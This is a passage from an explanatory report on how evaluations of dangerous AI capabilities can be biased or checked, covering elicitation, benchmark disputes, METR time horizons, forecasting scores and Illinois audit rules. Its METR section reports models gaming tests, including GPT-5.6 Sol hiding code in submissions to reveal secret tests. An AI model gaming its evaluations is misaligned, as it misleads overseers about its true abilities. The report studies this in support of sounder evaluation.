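A recovery rate therefore measures how well the testers did and shouldn't be used to adjust other scores. If a team with a 75% recovery rate gets 40 from a new model, dividing by 0.75 does not give the model's true ability. The rate is most useful when it is low, because a team that can't recover a planted ability has little basis for declaring that another model lacks an ability. A team that succeeds may still miss ordinary failures.

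Evaluators can check for ordinary failures by comparing their score with one that someone else has already obtained. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its July 2026 guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. This comparison would have exposed the fault in Japan's harness, since Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 was far higher. The method works only where a trustworthy score already exists, and unreleased models rarely have one.

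### Separate tasks for tuning and scoring

A written procedure makes it harder to stop early without anyone noticing. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist that its staff use across subjects. They establish a baseline, run a small pilot, fix obvious failures, work through the prompting techniques that might help, and report the ones that didn't. AISI cites research in which better elicitation helped as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

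The international network's guide adds a rule to stop this effort from inflating the score. Evaluators should explore with two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the tasks, and use the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. They shouldn't look at this last group while tuning.

If an evaluator picks the best of many prompts and reports its score on the tasks used to pick it, luck inflates the score, as it does when a company publishes only its best result. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 tasks, and the model solves 40% on average with each. The best of the 20 would typically score about 49%, but only around 40% on new tasks.

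The rule makes scores less precise when tasks are scarce. If only 25 of the 100 tasks remain for scoring, the standard error on a score of 40% doubles from about 5 percentage points to 10, which would make that score hard to distinguish from a threshold of 50%. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of tasks could tune on a much smaller share.

Using separate tasks for tuning and scoring doesn't guarantee effort either. An evaluator could tune two prompts halfheartedly, score them on fresh tasks and still follow the rule. The guide therefore asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, what they discarded and why. AISI describes its reporting of failed techniques as a way to share knowledge among staff. An outsider would need to see such a record to judge an evaluator's effort, ideally alongside a preregistered minimum budget and number of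 methods.

### More effort than an attacker could make

Evaluators can also try too hard, or at least in ways no real attacker could copy. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers to a task and counted it as solved if any of them was right. In half of the main runs, the model also learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. In the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests when the researchers counted only the first or last answer.

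Instant feedback on mistakes is more realistic for some dangers than for others. A hacker often gets it from the attack itself, which either works or fails. Someone following a laboratory procedure may wait days to discover a mistake and may never learn which step caused it. A biology score that depends on instant correction may therefore overstate what a real attacker could do.

A longer test also gives a model more opportunities to cheat. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. When METR's reviewers removed the successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

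Redwood Research considers testers who are stronger than the attackers they represent. A team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and would be more skilled. If that team fails, that is good evidence that a lone attacker would fail too, but if it succeeds, we don't know whether one person could do the same.

Cost helps to separate these cases. AISI and Irregular use the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. If each attempt costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, a success costs $200, which almost any criminal could afford. At $10,000 an attempt, a success would cost $200,000, and the same 5% success rate would matter mainly for governments and organised groups. The cost per success tends to fall as the token budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go into hopeless attempts. AISI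 suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. That is a sensible way to save money, but a well-funded attacker may pay far more for a success, and falling prices will bring today's expensive attacks within reach of more people.

An evaluator who wants an alarming result can test with a government's resources and then write as if a lone criminal had them. One who wants a reassuring result can test with a beginner's methods, even though experts will also use the model. Both would be harder if evaluators had to describe the attacker's skill, budget and access before testing, and afterwards publish the full curve of scores against budget. A reader who thinks attackers have ten times as much money as the evaluator assumed could then look up the score at that budget.

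## Running and scoring the same test twice

If evaluators publish their tools, budget and settings, someone else can repeat the test. This has rarely happened with tests of dangerous capabilities, so the fullest records of repeated tests come from tests of general ability, where companies want high scores. A mathematics benchmark and a public ranking of chatbots show how much scores can change when someone measures again, and METR's work on GPT-5.4 shows how much they can change when people only re-examine the same runs.

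### A mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard problems that Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had managed only 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI tested the released model and found that it solved about 10%.

By then the first figure had become controversial. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. The contract had required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming it as a sponsor. OpenAI gave permission shortly before the o3 announcement, about six weeks after Epoch AI had introduced the benchmark. Epoch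 AI then disclosed the funding but not OpenAI's access to the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had known about neither.

Critics suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had only a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to do this. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure but would not vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested the model on the held-out problems.

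The drop from 25% to 10% is weak evidence that OpenAI trained the model on the answers. OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems that Epoch AI used in April, so a model that had memorised them should have done well both times. Tuning would explain the gap better, because adjusting OpenAI's harness on these problems until the score looked good would have raised OpenAI's figure but not Epoch AI's. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this.

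There are several innocent explanations too. OpenAI had run o3 with an unusually large computing budget and on an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. OpenAI staff also said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. The budget alone might account for much of the gap, since a tenfold increase in tokens added about 12 points on average in McFadyen and colleagues' later tests. The gain for o3 might have been larger or smaller. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since it would typically produce a difference of about 4 points with this many problems. But the model, problems, harness and budget may all have changed at once, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed to the 15-point gap.

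The held-out problems allow a more direct test for leaked answers, because one run can cover both groups of problems with the same model, harness and budget. Suppose a model solves 25% of the problems whose solutions its developer has seen. If the 50 held-out problems are equally hard and nothing leaked, it should solve 12 or 13 of them, and it would solve five or fewer less than 1% of the time. The test would miss a small advantage, since solving ten of the 50 would be well within chance. OpenAI also receives the text of the held-out problems, so in principle it could hire mathematicians to solve them.

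Private questions can also have side effects. In Dave and colleagues' simulated market, switching to them brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few.

Both of o3's scores also depended on problems that contained mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Where the official answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly lost the point, and a second team using the same answer key would have repeated the error. A model that keeps reproducing the key's wrong answers has probably seen the key, unless it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the problems.

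OpenAI stood to gain from a high score. Epoch AI had a reason to please OpenAI, its sponsor, because OpenAI had commissioned more problems. Epoch AI still published the lower figure. Its contract let it test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written consent to share the questions with a third team.

### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better answer. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, describe this anonymity as a protection against bias. Anonymity doesn't stop a company from entering many models and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) presents the evidence about Meta's 27 private variants.

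To see why this inflates a score, suppose a company submits 20 equally good variants, and each rating contains a random error drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. About one error in 20 is larger than 1.64σ, so on average one of the company's variants will have an error that large. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are below x standard deviations is Φ(x)²⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x standard deviations. Under that distribution, the largest error averages 1.87σ.

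The common approximation from the simulated market, σ√(2 ln N), gives 2.45σ for 20 variants, which is about 31% too high. The formula is an upper bound, and the exact value approaches it only slowly as N grows.

| Number of equally good variants | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Common approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
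| 27 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |

If σ is 10 rating points, the best of 20 identical variants would appear almost 19 points better than it is. On the Arena's scale, a 19-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. Users would hardly notice the difference, but it could lift a model several places where ratings are close together.

The platform replied that any company could submit more models, so those that submitted fewer were not treated unfairly. It also argued that private testing helps developers learn which version people prefer, and it disputed the assumption that all variants are equally good. When variants differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score selects for quality as well as luck.

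This last objection is fair, but it only reduces the problem. Suppose the variants' true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the random error. The best-rated of 20 would on average score about 26 points above the group's mean, and half of that lead would be luck. The platform could remove the lucky half by discarding the votes used to choose the winner and scoring it on a fresh set.

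New votes help only if they go to the model that the company releases. Meta advertised a rating that put its Llama 4 Maverick model in second place, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the platform tested it. The platform changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

### METR's second look at GPT-5.4

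METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, which it calculates at a success rate of 50%, while AISI uses 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model attempts each task six times, METR fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5.4's horizon dropped from about 13 hours to 6 entirely because of reviewers' decisions about which successes to count. OpenAI used this drop as an example of models exploiting tests. A few such decisions can change the measured horizon a lot because long tasks are scarce. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. With six attempts at each, about 30 runs determine the top end of the curve. METR warns that measurements above 16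 hours are unreliable.

The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
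|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every cheat as a failure can make a model look too weak, because it may have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks. For a hacking threshold, the cheating may be the most relevant result, since a model that extracts hidden source code from a test machine has shown some skill at hacking.

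METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In November, a METR paper by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that models were quickly gaining the skills that AI research requires, and that measuring those skills was becoming more difficult.

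### Scoring without knowing the model

Deciding what counts as cheating takes judgement, because a model can violate the intent of its instructions without exploiting an obvious bug. At METR, staff and automated searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. METR does not mention hiding the model's identity from the reviewers in its description of this process.

A reviewer who knows the model and the threshold can stop checking passes once the count gives the result they want. In the earlier example, Model B passed 55 tasks, 15 of those passes were not real, and the threshold was 50. A reviewer who wants to clear the model can stop after striking out six passes, while one who wants to flag it can strike out five and accept the rest. Neither has to be dishonest about any single run. Murrie's forensic experts leaned towards the side they thought had hired them, even though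 most probably tried to be fair.

Blind scoring makes it much harder for reviewers to bias the result. Someone removes the model's name from each transcript, mixes in transcripts from other models, and passes them to reviewers who know neither the threshold nor the running total. The reviewers apply a definition of cheating that the evaluator wrote beforehand. Two reviewers score each transcript separately, and the evaluator publishes how often they disagreed.

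The reviewers also need to see failures and successes that nobody flagged. A failure might be caused by a broken task or a harness that lost the model's work. If reviewers look for mistakes only among suspicious successes, their corrections can only lower the score. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey had the same flaw.

Anonymity is hard to maintain, however. Bansal and Maini point out that a voter on Chatbot Arena can ask a model what it is. A model's style can also sway a scorer who isn't trying to identify the model. To show this, they trained one copy of a small model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and another on answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Claude then each chose between the two copies' answers to about 800 requests. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred the GPT-4o-trained copy 39% of the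 time.

Many dangerous-capability tests use an AI model as the grader. For these tests, hiding the name is not enough, and the evaluator should also check whether a grader from another company gives similar scores.

### What a second team needs

A second team should first repeat the test exactly, then change one thing at a time to find out what the result depends on. For a dangerous-capability test, it needs:

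- **The same model version**, with the same safeguards and reasoning settings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need lasting access to a model even after newer versions replace it.
- **The same tasks and scoring rules.** If two teams each draw their own 100 tasks from a large pool and the model solves 40% on average, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 7 percentage points. Using the same tasks removes the part of that error that comes from one team drawing easier ones.
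- **The same harness and budget**, including the tools, tokens, attempts and time allowed.
- **The raw transcripts**, including those of failed runs. Without them, a second team could not have found the successes that METR removed from GPT-5.4's score.

Time also limits repeat testing. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A full repeat would often have to wait until after release, when the company has less reason to help.

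Checking the analysis takes much less work than rerunning the test, if the data are public. METR publishes the raw data and code behind its time horizons, and a blogger used them to test one of its assumptions. METR estimates how long most tasks take people by averaging only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts lengthened the task estimates and raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend looks more trustworthy than any single model's horizon. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the estimates, and the blogger has asked for the data needed to check.

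### Tasks too dangerous to share

The transcript of a successful dangerous-capability test may contain a working attack, so the record a second team most needs is also the most dangerous to publish. The problem is smaller for hacking than for biological weapons, because a software flaw loses much of its danger once people have installed the fix, and a weapon recipe has no such fix. AISLE, for example, could recheck some of Anthropic's findings because the flaws were already public.

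A second team can work under supervision instead. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing protections from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which files, and secure on-site reading rooms. Governments can also share hazardous tasks with each other, as the British and American institutes could when they tested Kimi K3 together. But whoever holds the material usually chooses who sees it, and a company could pick a second team it expects to agree with the first. Few people have both the expertise and the clearance for this work, so the second team may also share the first team's assumptions.

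Evaluators could also publish everything about a set of harmless tasks that use the same harness and scoring rules as the dangerous ones. Outsiders could rerun those tasks and catch a technical fault like the one in Japan's test of GLM-5.3. Epoch AI does something similar with FrontierMath. It has published 12 of the 338 problems, along with records of models' attempts.

But a public sample can't show whether the secret tasks are any good. Expert mathematicians had vetted FrontierMath's problems, yet Epoch AI took about a year and a half to issue a correction for errors in 42% of them. Only people who can read the tasks can find such errors, and for a biological-weapons test, those people may all work for the evaluator.

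## Comparing past judgements with what happened

Outsiders who can't see a secret test can still compare what people expected of AI models with what the models later did. This is called retrospective scoring, and it works only if people recorded their judgements before anyone knew the outcome. In biology, the best public set of such judgements comes from a research group that studies forecasting, not from the companies or their evaluators.

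### When models would match virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). The institute asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that likelihood would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a new ability, and when they expected such abilities to arrive.

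The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, SecureBio developed the 322-question test with 57 virologists. Most participants did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

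The typical forecast was therefore at least five years too late. Part of the mistake may have been misjudging what models could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the test's makers were surprised to find that models had begun to overtake experts a year earlier. SecureBio, which has an interest in alarming results, built the test and helped to measure the outcome. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below world-class experts to comfortably above them within a year, but this was on the same test.

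The timing of the check makes the forecasters look worse than they may have been. A check made in 2025 could show that a forecast of 2030 or later was too late, but not that it was too early. The institute thinks that a second ability, answering long questions about biological threats, probably also arrived earlier than forecast. Suppose the panel had given each of 13 abilities a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2025. If those forecasts were sound and the abilities were independent, two or more would still arrive by then about 38% of the time. Scoring the panel fairly requires its probabilities for all the abilities by one date, including those that didn't arrive.

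### The Brier score and the direction of an error

The usual way to grade such probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose an evaluator gives each of ten events a 10% chance and four of them happen. The four that happened each contribute (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and the other six each contribute (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01. The score is the average of these ten numbers, 0.33. If the evaluator had said 40% each time, the four would have contributed 0.36 each and the six 0.16 each, for a score of 0.24.

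The score doesn't show whether the evaluator's forecasts were too high or too low. An evaluator who gives each of ten events a 90% chance, when only six happen, also scores 0.33. Subtracting the average forecast from the share of events that happened shows the direction of the error. This signed error is 40% − 10% = +30 percentage points for the first evaluator, whose forecasts were too low, and 60% − 90% = −30 points for the second, whose forecasts were too high. If the events were new dangerous abilities, the first evaluator would have been too reassuring and the second too alarming.

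When a forecaster gives the same probability f to every event and a share o of them happen, the Brier score is

(f − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is the square of the signed error, which is 0.09 for both evaluators. The second is 0.24 for both, and an evaluator could reduce it only by distinguishing the events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

A signed error can also hide mistakes. If one evaluator had made both sets of forecasts, the errors of +30 and −30 points would average to zero, even though all 20 forecasts were badly off. It is therefore better to calculate the signed error separately for low and high forecasts and report it beside the Brier score.

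Ten events are enough to expose a large error if they are independent. If each had a 10% probability, four or more would happen only about 1.3% of the time. But dangerous abilities tend to appear together, so one unexpectedly good model could pass four tests in the same week. Those passes would be closer to one piece of evidence against the 10% estimate than to four.

### An error in the other direction

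The institute later ran a second survey, in which 77 forecasters predicted the result of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. Parry and colleagues report these median forecasts of the share who would complete the core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | +15 |
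| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

Forecasters underestimated AI on a written test in the first study but overestimated it in a laboratory in the second, where the signed error was about −22 points for the group that had AI. Raising every forecast to correct the first error would have made the second one worse. An evaluator's bias on written tests therefore may not predict its bias on practical tasks.

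The virologists did worst, mostly because they overestimated novices, expecting 30% to succeed without any AI. They were about as wrong as the superforecasters about the difference AI would make. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

The two surveys' forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The first panel had said the yearly risk of a large epidemic would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists. AI had done so by the second survey, yet the new panel's median for 2028 was 0.3%, even though its question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps the new panel gave test scores less weight. Or people may react more strongly to a hypothetical result than to a real one, in which case a company shouldn't rely on experts' predictions of how worried they would be. Asking the same people the same questions before and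 after a result would help to show which explanation is right.

### Two precautions from 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with biological weapons. Its policy required them for any model that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but could not rule out that it did.

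Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tasks. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also cited trials with novices in which Opus 4 performed much better than Google search or earlier models. But Anthropic had decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 that its next top model would get the stricter safeguards even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Anthropic would probably have applied the safeguards whatever the tests showed, so its decision to use them is weak evidence of how dangerous it thought the model was.

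In July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" of this, but reasoned that although each recent model had been only a little better than the last, several small improvements could together reach the threshold. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying the company "can't say for sure" that the model had the ability.

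The test results were mixed:

- On virology troubleshooting, ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- On questions about faulty laboratory instructions, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs.
- SecureBio chose ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, but picking questions that o3 fails favours any newcomer.
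- Seven experts thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a partly trained attacker back by months.

Both companies paid something for their caution. Filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate researchers.

### What the companies learned later

Anthropic published more evidence in September 2025. In its trials, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans, with fewer critical failures, than those with only the internet. A pilot in a real laboratory the year before had found no benefit from an earlier Claude, but it had only eight participants.

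Active Site's larger trial also found no significant benefit. Its models included Opus 4 and o3, but it did not test Opus 4 alone or include ChatGPT Agent.

By February 2026, Anthropic was describing biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. OpenAI repeated its "definitive evidence" sentence for GPT-5 and was still "treating" new models as High in biology in August 2026.

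Supporters of the 2025 decisions can cite the planning trials and critics can cite the laboratory results, but both are compatible with "could not rule out", as almost any result would be. The phrase could describe a 2% chance or a 60% chance, and it gives no date after which it could be judged wrong.

The table shows what Anthropic's statement lacked and how a scorable version might have looked. The details of that version are invented.

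| What a scorable judgement needs | Anthropic's statement | A version that outsiders could score |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | "Could not rule out" | 30% |
| A date | None | By the end of 2025 |
| A clear outcome | The model can "significantly assist" people with basic training | Novices with AI complete the core tasks at least twice as often as novices without it |
| Test conditions | None for later tests | A laboratory trial with at least 150 people, using leading models without filters |
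| A judge | Anthropic | A trial team outside the company |

Active Site's trial would have settled this forecast. The novices with AI did not succeed twice as often, so a forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09 and one of 80% would have scored 0.64. One score is weak evidence about a forecaster, but a few dozen would start to show a pattern.

Stating a probability would also let readers distinguish what a company believes from how careful it wants to be. Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If the chance is usually close to 10%, about nine in ten of those precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. Without the stated probabilities, a critic could take nine false alarms as proof of exaggeration, even though the company's estimates were well calibrated.

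OpenAI's 2026 warning about hacking had a clearer outcome. In August the company could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. In September, *Safety overview for GPT-6 Astra* confirmed that it had. Testers could settle the question because they can let a model attack real software under controlled conditions, whereas nobody can safely test a biological attack. However, OpenAI had given no probability to score, and it judged the outcome itself, so it was free to confirm its own warning.

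### Why the absence of an attack proves little

If nobody uses AI to make a biological weapon, that could mean the warnings about it were wrong or that the safeguards worked. The lack of attacks after the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was ambiguous in the same way.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, puts the number of cases at five. These cases suggest that some people seek this kind of help, but they don't show that Claude's answers would have made the difference between failure and success. Evaluators can avoid this problem by forecasting what people can do with the filters switched off, as they were for Active Site's participants.

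Forecasts about the effect of safeguards are harder to score. The experts in the 2025 study put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at 0.4% if safeguards against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders were also in place. The world will either adopt these measures or not, so at most one forecast can be compared with what happens.

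Even that forecast would take centuries to check, because such epidemics are rare. If the true risk is a constant 1.5% a year, the chance of no epidemic in N years is 0.985ᴺ, which falls below 5% only after about 198 years. A decade without an epidemic would be likely whether the annual risk was 0.3% or 1.5%.

Companies also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and revised the one for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons in May. It has also changed the threshold behind the Opus 4 decision, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now applies to models that significantly help people "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. One definition in the May 2025 report covered help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon, but a passage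 elsewhere in the report used "and". A model that could help someone make a weapon but not use it might meet the "or" version of the threshold but not the "and" version.

Some of these changes are improvements, and Anthropic logs them publicly. But a company that can revise the wording after making a forecast can change whether the forecast counts as right. Scorers should use the wording in force on the day of the forecast, even if the company has since improved it.

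An old judgement can also look sound because no one has reported whether it was right. In May 2025 Anthropic said it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards and that it might drop them if not. Nine months later it still described the evidence on biology as ambiguous. Without a deadline, readers may never notice that a promised verdict is missing. A scorer could fix this by recording unresolved forecasts as a separate category of result and publishing how many each company has.

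### Forecasts that evaluators could make

Evaluators don't have to predict catastrophes to build up a record. Before they test a new model, they could predict:

- its score on each test, as a range that should contain the true figure 80% of the time
- the chance that a second team with its own harness will get a score at least 5 points higher
- the share of the software flaws it reports that maintainers will confirm
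- the result of the next laboratory trial.

Predicted ranges quickly show whether an evaluator is biased in one direction. Suppose an evaluator gives 80% ranges for 50 scores. About 40 of the scores should fall inside their ranges. If only 25 do, the evaluator was too confident, and if 22 of the 25 misses are above the range, the evaluator also underestimates new models.

Anthropic noted in October 2024 that "quantitative predictions may become necessary". Its policy had required a safety margin for larger models it had not yet built, but it could not confidently predict their abilities and relied on rough estimates. The company has since promised to grade its progress on a public list of safety goals, and it could grade its capability forecasts in the same place. An outsider should check the grades, since GovAI points out that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on what the company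 says about itself.

OpenAI already scores probability forecasts made by its models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which a model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. OpenAI could ask its staff for similar estimates about the next model. Staff would also need to agree on what a result means. For example, the same system card reports an outside firm's test of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could do alone, but no one had set a level at which the result would be worrying.

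Some existing forecasts have yet to be tested. After learning the result of Active Site's trial, Parry and colleagues' panel predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated it with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. With about 77 people in the AI group, the standard error on a rate of 7% is about 3 percentage points. A repeat with 2026 models that found 4% or 10% would therefore be consistent with the panel's forecast, but 25% would suggest that the forecast was much too low.

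The two surveys showed that skill at predicting test scores differs from skill at judging danger. The two kinds of forecast need separate scores, because quick tests can provide many forecasts a year and laboratory trials only a few. A combined record could consist mostly of test-score forecasts and give a false impression of skill at judging danger.

### Safe predictions

Evaluators who know that someone will score them may stick to easy questions. For example, an evaluator who gives a 99% chance that each new model will beat the last one on some test will usually be right and have a Brier score close to zero, but these predictions aren't useful.

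Comparing the evaluator with a simple rule, such as extending the recent trend, removes most of the reward for choosing easy questions. The skill score is 1 − B/R, where B is the evaluator's Brier score and R is the rule's. On the easy question, the rule would also give 99%, so the evaluator's skill is zero. On harder questions, an evaluator who scores 0.20 where the rule scores 0.25 has a skill of 0.2. Parry and colleagues also used a scoring method that rewards forecasts for being both informative and accurate. Someone other than the evaluator should choose the questions, and all evaluators should answer the same ones.

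Evaluators can also play safe by shading their numbers. An evaluator who believes there is a 30% chance that a model will pass a threshold might say 20% to please the company. This makes the expected Brier score worse. If the true chance is q and the evaluator says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. But saying 20% instead of 30% adds only 0.01, which is a small penalty compared with the benefit of keeping a client.

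The signed error detects this habit better, given enough forecasts. If events with a true chance of 30% are repeatedly forecast at 20%, the 10-point gap reaches twice its standard error after about 84 independent forecasts. Eighty-four forecasts about a single model would not be enough, because its results tend to rise and fall together. Scorers would need to combine forecasts about many models over several years, and an evaluator could be quite biased before the record showed it.

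Evaluators can also make their own predictions come true. A team that has forecast a low score can stop trying to get a higher one once the result matches, and its forecasts will look very accurate. A second team that doesn't know the forecast should therefore take the measurement.

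## The 2026 rules on who may evaluate AI companies

Someone has to appoint that second team and require the company to give it access. Until 2026, this was mostly up to the AI companies. That year, Illinois and California passed laws on outside evaluators, members of Congress introduced a federal bill, and six companies made promises to the White House. Evaluators also wrote rules for themselves.

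How much these rules would reduce bias depends on who picks and who pays the evaluator, who can withhold the findings, and who checks their accuracy. Gujarat's reform stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, and sent a second team to repeat some of the readings. None of the American rules does all of this.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, these companies must hire an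 outside auditor every year.

The company picks the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor on a fixed fee may still favor the company in the hope of getting next year's contract. Gujarat's old rules barred auditors from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, but Illinois's audit provisions set no such limit.

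The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy, so they may have no unredacted version to check if they suspect that the company cut something merely because it was embarrassing.

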